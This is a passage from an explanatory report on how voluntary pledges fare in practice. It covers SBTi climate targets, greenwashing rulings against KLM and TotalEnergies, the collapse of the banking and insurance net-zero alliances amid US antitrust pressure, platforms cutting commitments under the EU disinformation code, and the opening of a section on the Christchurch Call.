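For example, a company that emits 100,000 tonnes in 2025 might plan to reach 10,000 by 2050 in a straight line, cutting 3,600 tonnes a year. It should then emit 82,000 tonnes in 2030. If it emits 92,000 instead, it has to cut 4,100 tonnes a year to reach 10,000 by 2050. The company has missed more than half of the cut planned for the first five years, but its required annual cut rises by only about 14%. SBTi has not yet set the minimum progress companies must make before they can set new targets.

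Hans and Mooldijk welcome the new requirement for a plan but think the rules give companies too much choice. Two similar companies could set very different Scope 3 targets and receive the same approval. Some could leave out the emissions from customers using their products. SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) describes this exception as tightly constrained. A company needs SBTi's permission to use it, and must set a long-term target and report the emissions every year.

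SBTi also dropped a draft rule that would have gradually required large electricity users to match their consumption hour by hour with low-carbon power. Under the final version, companies can meet Scope 2 targets by buying certificates for low-carbon power generated at any time in the same year, so a factory that runs at night can count midday solar power. Large users only have to report how much of their consumption they match hourly.

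### Retreats and targets that held

Several oil, gas and financial firms had weakened or abandoned their targets by 2025, according to National Sustainability News' *Talk of a 'net-zero recession' is overblown* (2025). BP pledged in 2020 to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It lowered the target to 25% in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. In 2024 Shell dropped a target to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 45% by 2035, but kept its net-zero goal for 2050.

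The Brazilian meat company JBS later described its pledge to reach net zero by 2040 as "never a promise", according to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* (2025).

Most large companies have formally kept their targets. Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026) puts those companies' combined revenue at about $40 trillion a year. EHS Today's *Net Zero Commitments Continue* (2026) reports that the 64% share was broadly unchanged from 2025. Both articles use figures from Net Zero Tracker, a research group that follows 4,062 governments and companies. Its *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that 92% of them had kept the same or a similar target status over the year. But few governments or companies were setting targets for the first time, and some of the largest companies were quietly changing theirs.

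The consultancy PwC found that 82% of companies that disclosed their targets kept or accelerated them in 2025, and that more raised their ambitions than lowered them, according to OneStop ESG's *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets* (2026). That figure would exclude companies that have stopped disclosing, and the 2020 results suggest there may be many of them.

A company can also keep a target without being on course to meet it. *Are big companies doing enough to meet climate goals?* (Amin, 2026) describes a growing gap between what companies promise and what they deliver.

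Many of the targets also lack basic elements of a credible plan. In 2025 Net Zero Tracker judged that only 90 of 1,245 company net-zero targets (7%) met its minimum integrity criteria, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. That was twice as many as a year earlier.

The *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor*, which the NewClimate Institute produces with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, examines fewer companies in more depth. Its 2025 edition covered 20 large companies in technology, fashion, food and car making. Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025) reports that none earned even a middling grade for its climate strategy. Many had targets that SBTi or a similar body had approved, according to NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account*. The ratings judge plans against the raters'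 view of what a good strategy contains, so they can show that a plan is weak but not that a company broke a promise.

### What courts have ordered

The clearest penalties have come from courts applying consumer law. They have punished companies for misleading customers, and the sums have been small.

In March 2024 the Amsterdam court ruled that 15 of 19 KLM advertisements challenged by the campaign group Fossil Free were misleading. It did so even though SBTi had approved KLM's emissions targets. Some of the advertisements promoted "CO2ZERO", a scheme in which passengers could pay towards tree planting or sustainable fuel. The court held that these measures had only a marginal effect and that KLM had wrongly suggested a direct link between a passenger's payment and the impact of the flight.

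KLM had to pay €18,211.53 in legal costs and nothing else. The court refused Fossil Free's request for a ban on similar advertising, with a penalty of €100,000 for each breach. It also refused to order published corrections or a warning about flying to be placed on KLM's website and tickets. KLM had already withdrawn the advertisements, and the judges thought a ban on anything similar would be so broad that it might deter lawful statements. They did not decide whether KLM's targets were adequate or whether it would meet them.

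A German court ruled in March 2025 that Lufthansa had misled consumers about its efforts to reduce the impact of flying, according to TerraDaily.

In October 2025 a French court became the first to rule that a major oil and gas company had misled consumers about its climate strategy. Greenpeace France and two other NGOs had sued TotalEnergies over a campaign that accompanied its 2021 name change from Total. The company argued that its "ambition" to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 was only an aspiration. According to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025), the judges held that consumers would understand it as a concrete commitment. They also found that TotalEnergies had misled people by leaving out the assumptions behind its claim. A company that argues, as JBS did, that it never made a promise may therefore struggle to persuade a court, at least if it used the claim to sell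 something.

The Paris Judicial Court (2025) gave TotalEnergies a month to remove one statement from its French website, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay. The company also had to link to the ruling on its home page for 180 days and pay the three NGOs a total of €39,000, made up of €8,000 each in damages and €15,000 between them for legal costs. TotalEnergies said it would not appeal.

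Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025) notes that the court found only three of the 44 communications challenged by the NGOs to be misleading commercial practices. The court dismissed the complaints about natural gas and biofuels because those messages were not directly connected with selling energy to consumers. It refused to restrict the company's future statements, and it had no power to judge whether TotalEnergies' carbon neutrality plan was credible.

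The judges referred several times to the EU's new greenwashing rules, which had not yet taken effect. Companies now have to back up any future climate goal they advertise to consumers, but they can avoid this by not advertising the goal.

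## The net-zero alliances of banks, insurers and asset managers

Financial firms made many of their net-zero pledges jointly, through separate alliances for banks, insurers and asset managers that began in 2020 and 2021. Most of the relevant emissions came from the companies these firms lent to, insured or invested in. After US politicians alleged that joint climate commitments broke antitrust law, many of the largest members left. The insurers' alliance closed in April 2024 and the banks' in October 2025, while the asset managers' alliance survived by dropping its 2050 goal. A large study of European banks found no sign that joining the banks' alliance had changed their lending.

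### What members promised

All three alliances belonged to the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, an umbrella group whose roughly 450 members were responsible for about $130 trillion in assets, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance gave each bank 18 months from joining to set its first 2030 targets for the emissions of the clients it financed. Within 36 months, the bank's targets had to cover a significant majority of those emissions across nine sectors, including coal, oil and gas, and power generation. The targets also had to fit a path to 1.5°C of warming, and the bank had to report on them every year. But the alliance did not require banks to stop lending to any industry, and in its published guidance it denied any aim to "directly regulate capital flows".

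Asset managers signed a ten-point commitment. According to a summary by IIGCC (2023), a European investors' group, one point was to set an interim target for the share of their assets they would manage in line with reaching net zero by 2050. The insurers' alliance developed a protocol for setting targets and helped create a standard for measuring the emissions of insured customers.

Only members of the banking alliance could punish a bank that fell behind. A steering group of 14 member banks and one UN representative ran the alliance. Under its accountability procedure, a bank that missed a deadline for setting targets had to apply for an extension, generally of no more than a year. If it still had no valid targets, the group could label it "inactive" for up to six months and then remove it from the public list. There is no known case of the group removing a bank.

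That procedure covered banks that failed to set targets but not those that missed them. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, call the alliance one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, but they could not tell whether a bank that broke its commitments would face any sanction.

### The insurers leave

The German reinsurer Munich Re left the insurers' alliance on 31 March 2023, citing "material antitrust risks" because the members made up so much of the insurance market. On 15 May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members, demanding information and questioning whether the alliance's requirements were legal, according to Cadwalader's *Republican AGs Probe Insurers’ Participation in Industry Climate Groups*. Ten days later Axa, which had chaired the alliance, left, as did Scor and Allianz, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurers Quit Climate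 Club in Droves After Threats From GOP* (2023).

By early June, 15 insurers had left. According to Insurance Journal's *Breakup of Insurers’ Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears* (2023), only Munich Re publicly explained its decision. It had left before the letter and did not mention the attorneys general. The role of American pressure is therefore partly an inference, but a reasonable one. Each US state has its own insurance regulator, and S&P Global Market Intelligence noted that many of the European companies that left earned a significant share of their premiums in the United States, although some insurers with very little American business also left.

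Only 11 of the alliance's 30 members remained at the last count, according to Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose*. The UN Environment Programme, which had convened the alliance, closed it on 25 April 2024.

### The banks loosen their rules, then close

American banks threatened to leave the banking alliance in 2022, when a UN campaign that accredited its pledges set strict rules on phasing out coal, oil and gas. They stayed until after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. The six largest left between late December 2024 and early January 2025, and Canada's six largest followed before the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025).

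The alliance still had 134 members that spring, down from a peak of nearly 150. In April, members voted to drop the requirement that targets strictly follow a 1.5°C path. The rulebook's title changed from "guidelines" to "guidance", and its requirements became recommendations, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Large banks kept leaving after the alliance weakened its rules. HSBC left in July 2025, and Barclays and UBS soon followed. Barclays cited the earlier departures, saying that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". On 27 August the steering group paused the alliance's work and called a vote, and on 3 October the members chose to cease operations immediately.

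Investors seem to have done little to punish banks for leaving. In *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found that exits had no significant effect on share prices. They attributed this to the alliance's declining credibility.

### The asset managers pause and return

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025, saying that membership had "subjected us to legal inquiries from various public officials". Shortly afterwards the initiative announced a review, stopped tracking what members did, and took the commitment and the list of signatories off its website (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2025).

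The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative announced on 29 October 2025 that it would no longer ask members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050. It formally relaunched on 25 February 2026. ESG Today's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative Relaunches* describes the old and new commitments.

| | Before the pause | After the relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | Net zero by 2050 | The "global goal" of net zero, with no date |
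| Interim targets | A share of assets to manage in line with net zero by 2050 | Near-term climate targets consistent with the global goal |
| Influence on companies they invest in | Voting and engagement consistent with net zero by 2050 | Support for companies in addressing material climate risks and opportunities |
| Number of commitments | Ten | Seven |

More than 250 managers signed the new version, down from about 330 before the pause. According to Manifest, none of the world's nine largest returned, although State Street kept its European business in the alliance. T. Rowe Price and Wellington did the same, which suggests that these firms were responding at least partly to American legal and political risk, rather than simply losing interest in climate targets.

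### The antitrust argument

US antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Republican officials argued that rival financial firms were doing this indirectly, by jointly pressing fossil fuel companies to produce less. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their combined shareholdings in coal producers to cut coal output.

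The suit relies on two federal laws: Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which restricts buying and using shares to reduce competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.*, the states' complaint treats membership in climate groups as "substantial evidence of a horizontal agreement", meaning an agreement between competitors.

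The federal government backed the states in May 2025, and on 1 August Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims proceed. He found the states' allegations plausible enough to pursue but did not decide whether the firms had broken the law. He cited the firms' decisions to join a climate initiative at around the same time and their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as signs of a possible agreement. A joint public pledge could therefore be used against the companies that made it, even if no document set a limit on coal production.

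Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million while denying wrongdoing. The settlement bars it for five years from urging any company to cut its carbon emissions, and from taking part in organisations that require members to make climate commitments. BlackRock and State Street have continued to fight the case. In their latest known filing, in May 2026, they asked the judge to throw out part of it, arguing that their investments were too far removed from the electricity prices consumers paid, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

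The Net-Zero Banking Alliance argued in its defence that its members acted separately. Its *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) made each bank responsible for "independently setting its own individual targets" and created no binding obligations. The asset managers also dispute the alleged harm. BlackRock told the court that coal production had fallen because power plants had been buying less coal for years. NYU Stern's *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) describes this as a strong case and predicts that the managers will win on appeal if they lose at trial.

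The more the alliances relied on the first defence, that their members acted independently, the less they could demand of those members. A rule that every member must stop lending to coal mines would have been a much firmer pledge and easy to check, but it would also have looked far more like the collective boycott that the officials alleged. Brazilian soy growers had called the Amazon traders' pact a cartel for much the same reason.

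Officials could also apply pressure without winning in court. A 2021 Texas law barred state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels, and the state blacklisted BlackRock. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes the firm's campaign to regain the favour of the state's leaders, who have since taken it off the list. In May 2026 BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, joined the governor to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians and other workers. By then the firm had largely stopped backing environmental and social proposals from shareholders. Its support fell from more than 40% of them in 2021 to under 2% in 2025.

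### Did membership change lending?

Sastry and colleagues used the European Central Bank's loan records to compare 34 banking groups that joined the alliance with almost 300 that did not. The members were larger, with average assets of €446 billion against about €30 billion. They also lent a larger share of their money to mining, including oil and gas (1.39% against 0.47%).

To allow for these differences, the researchers used a triple-difference design, as the 2020 study of the soy moratorium had. Suppose a member's lending to the sectors it has targeted grows by 2% while its other lending grows by 5%. If non-members' lending to the same sectors also lags their other lending by three points, membership has made no difference. In the strictest version, the researchers compared members' and non-members' loans to the same firms.

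A study of banks that joined a net-zero alliance found no sign that they had moved money away from the sectors they had promised to clean up, and could rule out a cut of more than 2.7%. After joining, members became about three percentage points more likely to start lending to a new firm in those sectors, compared with other banks, but only about 0.9 points more likely to end an existing relationship. They also did not speed up their financing of renewable power projects.

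Firms that borrowed mainly from members were no more likely to have a target approved by SBTi, as they might have been if the banks had instead kept their polluting clients and pushed them to change. The researchers also matched 844 firms to verified emissions data from the EU's carbon market and found no significant fall in emissions among those that borrowed from members. The banks themselves did benefit, as their environmental, social and governance ratings rose by more than half a notch on average after they joined. A full notch is, for example, the step from AA to AAA.

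The loan data end in 2023, about two years after most of these banks joined and seven years before their first targets were due. Some effects may take longer to appear, especially among clients that have to replace power stations or steelworks. The study also covers only euro-area banks, so it does not show how American members behaved.

A second study, *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), examined 59 banking groups that made nearly 40% of the world's syndicated loans (loans funded jointly by several banks) between 2015 and 2022. On average, the banks shifted lending away from high-emission industries, but those that had signed climate commitments did so no more than the rest. However, the study mainly tested older initiatives on disclosure and responsible finance, and used net-zero pledges only as an extra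 check.

By contrast, Kacperczyk and Peydró, cited by Hale and colleagues, found that banks with climate commitments did move loans from high-emitting firms to cleaner ones. Sastry and colleagues point out that results in this field depend heavily on how researchers define a polluting firm, partly because companies' reported emissions are unreliable. They avoided some of this problem by using the sectors each bank had chosen to target, which makes their study the better guide to this alliance.

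If they are right, closing the banking alliance may have had little direct effect on lending. Their findings also weaken the argument that the alliance deprived fossil fuel companies of credit, although the Texas suit concerns shareholders' influence over coal companies, not bank loans.

### Leaving an alliance and dropping a target

A bank that left the alliance could keep its own climate targets. Of the six American banks that quit, five still had theirs in spring 2025: JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. On 28 February the sixth, Wells Fargo, had abandoned its interim 2030 goals and its goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050. Ben Cushing of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, considers a bank's own targets far more important than its membership, though the group had judged these banks' targets too weak to meet global climate goals.

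HSBC credited the alliance with helping banks set their first targets and presented its departure as the next step, according to GTR's *SBTi urges banks to quit funding fossil fuel expansion*. But a bank can keep a headline target while relaxing the policies meant to achieve it. Gratton (2026) reports a finding by the campaign group ShareAction that HSBC and Santander had weakened their commitments to move money away from high-polluting clients. NatWest had lifted some of its bans on financing oil and gas producers, although another campaigner had praised it in 2025 for reducing its fossil fuel finance.

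A bank that leaves the alliance no longer has to follow a common timetable or submit its targets for review. Outsiders can still compare its reports with its earlier promises, but only while it keeps publishing those reports.

### What is left in 2026

The Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero, which UNEP (2024) describes as a "structured dialogue", replaced the insurers' alliance. Jessop (2024) reports in *Global Insurers’ Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus* that the forum has weaker membership requirements than the alliance did.

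Banks no longer have a net-zero alliance to join, but the former alliance's guidance remains online. The fourth and current version refers to banks in general instead of signatories, as earlier versions did. UNEP FI, the UN programme that hosted the alliance, was still publishing advice for banks in mid-2026, including a report on cutting emissions from road transport.

A bank that wants outside approval of its targets can apply to SBTi, which has a net-zero standard for financial institutions. This route may prove stricter on fossil fuels than the alliance was. A member of SBTi's expert advisory group told GTR that banks following SBTi's guidance must immediately start to phase out finance for oil and gas expansion. Because each bank applies separately, SBTi can reject a weak target without asking a committee of the bank's competitors.

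## The EU code on online disinformation

Since 2018, large online platforms have promised under an EU code to limit the spread of disinformation. On 1 July 2025 the code gained legal weight under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. The code has outlived the banks' and insurers' climate alliances, but in January 2025, as the platforms prepared for its new legal status, they cut the number of measures they signed up to by almost a third.

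### From general promises to 128 measures

The European Commission initiated the first code in 2018, and platforms and advertising associations signed it. Most disinformation is legal, unlike much of the terrorist content that platforms have separately pledged to remove, so governments could not simply order companies to take it down.

*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) reports that reviewers of the first version found similar faults. Some commitments were vague, the code set no measurable objectives, and nobody independently verified the platforms' claims. In May 2021 the European Commission published guidance on fixing these problems. According to the Commission, 34 signatories presented a stronger version in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 measures. It covers advertising that funds disinformation, political advertising, fake accounts and other manipulation, and support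 for users, researchers and fact-checkers.

Each commitment is divided into measures, and most measures specify what a platform has to report. Under Commitment 27, for example, platforms promised to give approved researchers access to sensitive data through an independent body. The commitment's measures required platforms to help develop and fund the body, share data through it, and join pilot projects until it existed. Platforms had to disclose their funding for the body and the number of research projects that received data. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months, and other signatories report once a year.

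Signatories choose which commitments to accept, partly because rules written for messaging apps, for example, have little relevance to a search engine. But even in 2022 the average service had signed up to only about 59% of the available measures.

Signatories also promised "structural indicators" to show whether disinformation was declining, but missed the deadline of nine months after signing. In a pilot study, the company TrustLab searched platforms in three countries for keywords linked to disinformation and measured how many of the results were false or misleading. This allowed it to compare platforms, but did not measure what many people see in personalised feeds without searching. The Commission says a first set of indicators has since come out.

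### How researchers scored the first reports

The platforms published their first reports in early 2023, 859 pages in all. Mündges and Park led a group of researchers who scored the response to each measure as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3). Two people scored each section independently, and the lead authors settled any differences. They also recorded whether a response left out information or figures that the code required.

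| Company | Measures with missing information | Measures with missing figures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter (now X) | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Some answers had little to do with the question. When asked how it helped users think critically about information, Instagram described a campaign that told young people about privacy settings and screen time. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067% of its monthly users, which the researchers thought implausibly low. Meta estimated around 5% for its own platforms.

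The platforms scored lowest on support for researchers, averaging 1.6. Their highest average was 2.2, for political advertising, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of that section because they banned political ads.

These scores measure how completely a platform reported, and the researchers did not systematically check whether the reports were true. A platform could therefore earn a 3 by thoroughly describing a programme that did not work.

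### What later assessments added

In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, a report for the European Digital Media Observatory (an EU-funded research network), Botan and Meyer (2025) assessed how platforms had reported on eight commitments in the first half of 2024. They compared the platforms' claims with outside sources where they could, and surveyed 91 media literacy experts, fact-checkers and researchers on how useful the platforms' efforts were.

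The two methods sometimes gave opposite results. TikTok's reporting on data access earned the top mark, but the experts rated its support for researchers as poor. They rated Meta's support as excellent, although its reports on data access were only partly complete. The survey's 91 respondents were spread over several fields and 25 countries, so its results are rough, but they suggest that a good report is weak evidence that researchers can use the data.

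Microsoft scored low on all eight commitments. Botan and Meyer caution that Bing and LinkedIn carry different risks from the other services, so the same efforts may not suit them.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) reviewed the next set of reports, for the second half of 2024. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (EFCSN, 2025) concluded that platforms still did not fully comply with their fact-checking commitments. YouTube had made no effort to integrate fact-checks, and LinkedIn relied on a single fact-checking partner for all of Europe. Meta's programme was among the best in many respects, but the network feared for the programme's future. Many fact-checking organisations depend on platform funding, so the network has a financial interest in these commitments.

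### What legal recognition changes

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to elections, public debate and public security, and to take reasonable measures against them. It does not specify what a platform should do about disinformation. A code can fill in that detail, much as the code for general-purpose AI does for the EU's AI Act.

At the signatories' request, the Commission and a board of national regulators agreed in February 2025 to recognise the 2022 text as a DSA code of conduct. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), the Commission may accept a large platform's full adherence to the code as an appropriate way to reduce risk. The Commission also uses the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform complies with the law,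 and the platform's yearly independent audit has to cover the commitments it signed.

When an audit finds problems, the platform has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations and report back. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only for breaking the DSA. A broken commitment can serve as evidence in such a case but is not itself an offence.

A platform can still decline individual commitments because the law requires it to reduce the risk, not to use the code's methods. *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, by Democracy Reporting International, explains that a platform that declines must show that its own measures work at least as well. An unexplained refusal can count against it. In *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025), Stephan Mündges, by then at the fact-checkers' network, said that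 if Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections, it would have to demonstrate that the notes were effective.

That gives platforms some room to argue. An auditor can easily see that a platform has not labelled posts as it promised, but will find it much harder to judge whether a different method reduces the risk equally well, especially when nobody has a reliable measure of how much disinformation there is.

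### What the platforms dropped

The signatories filed new lists of commitments in January 2025, as part of their request for recognition. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based NGO that has itself signed the code, compared them with the 2022 lists in its *Analysis of CoP Commitments*. It found that the number of subscribed measures fell from 855 to 586 across 11 services run by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, counting a measure once for each service that subscribes to it.

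| Area | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising that funds disinformation | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools and information for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code | 365 | 313 | −14% |
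| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The total understates the retreat because more than half of the remaining subscriptions concern the running of the code itself, such as attending its task force and maintaining its website. Excluding subscriptions of this kind, the number fell from 490 to 273, or 44%.

Microsoft cut the most, with Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft Advertising each dropping at least half of their measures. Bing, LinkedIn, Google Search and YouTube gave up fact-checking entirely. TikTok went from 114 measures to 72, Facebook from 112 to 96, and Instagram from 113 to 96. All four companies abandoned Commitment 27, on the independent body for researchers' access to data, although the European Digital Media Observatory had already begun setting one up.

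Only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok still had any fact-checking measures, and neither Meta, which owns the first two, nor TikTok promised to keep them. Meta said it would review its measures as its practices changed. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. TikTok made its fact-checking commitments conditional on similar services making them too, so TikTok can drop them if Meta does.

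### The reasons they gave

Google wrote that fact-checking was not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for Search and YouTube to reduce the risk of disinformation. It said users had other ways to check facts but did not list them in the document. Botan and Meyer later gave Google their top mark for its reporting on work with fact-checkers in the first half of 2024, so it had tried to keep at least some of the promises it dropped. According to EFCSN, Google also removed an extremely successful feature that displayed fact-checks in search results.

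LinkedIn argued that fact-checking was out of proportion to the risks on its service. Yet in its 2024 risk assessment, it had rated the risk from election misinformation as "high" and listed external fact-checkers among its safeguards. LinkedIn also dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and saying the terms were too vague.

TikTok and Google Advertising dropped every measure on political advertising because they ban political ads or planned to. This is a better reason than most, although Democracy Reporting International points out that a ban also needs enforcement, and that political actors got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures. The bans explain only part of the retreat, since subscriptions to measures outside political advertising still fell by 28%.

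### What happened to X after it left

Twitter left the code in May 2023, under its new owner, Elon Musk. Its only report under the 2022 version left many sections blank. The code had no penalty for leaving, but leaving did not exempt the company from the Digital Services Act.

In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against the company, now called X. They covered its handling of illegal content and information manipulation, along with its design, advertising transparency and data access for researchers. Two years later the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) gives three grounds:

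- X sold blue checkmarks for "verified" accounts in a way that deceived users.
- Its public database of advertisements was not transparent enough.
- It failed to give researchers access to public data.

The code had also asked platforms for searchable libraries of political ads and better data for researchers. But the DSA has its own rules on both, which bind very large platforms whether or not they have signed the code. The Commission did not fine X for leaving the code or for letting false claims spread. Its investigation into information manipulation, the subject closest to the code's purpose, continued after the fine, according to Digital Watch's *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act*.

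X has since agreed to improve the search tools in its ad database, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them from collecting it automatically, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission clarified several points, accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out.

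X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine in court.

X remains a signatory of a separate EU code on illegal hate speech, which the Commission has also recognised under the DSA, according to its *First results published under revised Code of conduct*.

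### The first reports and audits under the DSA

In March 2026 the signatories published their first reports since the code's recognition, covering July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) describes the reports' chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine but does not rate the platforms' performance.

The audits should reveal more. They first covered the disinformation code in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The audit reports are now coming out, but some were still missing on 1 December 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). The hate speech code was first audited a year earlier, and only five of its seven large signatories included full results. TikTok had not yet included its commitments, and X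 did not report on its commitments individually.

Auditors have been willing to criticise platforms. In the 2025 cycle, they gave a negative overall opinion to 19 of the 21 platforms with published reports, although they gave negative marks on only 6% of individual obligations, down from 11% the year before. But Mündges told Jahangir that the DSA leaves platforms "wiggle room" to set the benchmarks auditors use. The code could limit this by providing fixed measures, but only for the commitments a platform has kept.

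EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels NGO, argued in July that the code still has no proper way to hold platforms to their commitments and no definition of success. Platforms report how many posts they labelled or accounts they banned, which measures activity rather than effect. The group also noted that the European Board for Digital Services, which is made up of national regulators, had not mentioned the code at its latest meeting. The code is also absent from the board's summary of its November meeting (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

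Other NGOs still find the code useful. The French climate group QuotaClimat joined in October 2026 and says in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026) that for many civil society organisations the code is the only way to deal directly with large platforms. Democracy Reporting International says that such contact has led platforms to make timely decisions against disinformation. As of early 2025, the code's reports were also the only public source for how many researchers had applied to each platform for public data and how many it had turned down.

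### The free-expression objection

The code asks companies to act against speech that is mostly lawful, and it defines disinformation broadly enough to include false claims that people share in good faith. Since the code gained recognition under the DSA, a platform that does too little also risks a large fine, so it may find it safer to suppress too much. The DSA also requires platforms to consider freedom of expression, but a regulator can more easily point to a false post that spread widely than to a legitimate one that hardly anyone saw. Mündges and Park note that researchers disagree about how common disinformation is and how much it influences people, so the benefit that would justify this risk is also uncertain.

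Democracy Reporting International correctly replies that fact-checkers have never had the power to delete posts or control what platforms recommend. But their verdicts can still affect what people see. Meta says it makes posts less visible after fact-checkers rate them false, and TikTok uses fact-checks in its moderation.

A better defence of the code is that much of it has little to do with judging individual posts. Platforms can publish who paid for an advertisement, or give researchers data, without deciding whether anyone's opinion is true. The objection is strongest against fact-checking that leads a platform to hide posts, but it does not explain why platforms also halved their commitments to researchers.

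### Did legal backing rescue the code or shrink it?

One argument for recognition is that the voluntary code could do little. Twitter had submitted a nearly empty report and then left the code without penalty. Claes de Vreese of the University of Amsterdam told Jahangir that the voluntary code was not working as intended and that companies were leaving. After recognition, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all remained signatories. Auditors now have to check the commitments these companies retained, and the companies have to justify whatever they do in place of the ones they dropped.

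The opposite view is that platforms promised less because their promises were about to be audited. The timing supports this, since the companies made the cuts in the documents they filed for recognition, and LinkedIn cited auditing as a problem. Democracy Reporting International calls the worry about audits weak, because the code's measures are more specific than the DSA's requirements and so easier to audit. But that specificity may be what put companies off. An auditor can readily find that a platform has failed a specific measure, while the DSA's general duty to reduce risk gives the platform more say over how to measure success.

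The effect of recognition is hard to isolate because American politics changed at the same time. A new administration hostile to EU digital rules was taking office, and Meta had just turned against fact-checking in the United States. Platforms might have cut their fact-checking commitments even if the code had remained purely voluntary. The cuts to research and user tools fit the legal explanation better, although companies could also have hoped that the US government would protect them from demands for transparency.

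Recognition therefore seems to have left the EU with fewer promises, though they are somewhat harder to break. That could still be an improvement if the Commission makes platforms prove that their replacements work. The Commission can also enforce the underlying duty without a code. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had done too little to protect users from scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission is also exploring a new code on online scams. If it goes ahead, Meta may have to decide what to sign while facing a possible fine on the same subject.

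## The Christchurch Call and the industry forum on terrorist content

Since 2019, large platforms have promised to keep terrorist and violent extremist content off their services, under a joint pledge with governments called the Christchurch Call. They do much of the practical work through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body whose members share digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. The companies built the tools, and more keep joining. But footage of an attack can still reach millions of people, and outsiders cannot inspect the shared database.

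### What companies and governments promised

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He livestreamed the first 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook, according to the security news site HSToday. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reports in *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) that the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, and that the company took down 1.5 million copies over the next 24 hours.

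Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Call in Paris. Eight companies, 17 governments and the European Commission adopted it that day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*, which also records civil society groups' concerns about the process. The United States joined later, under President Biden.

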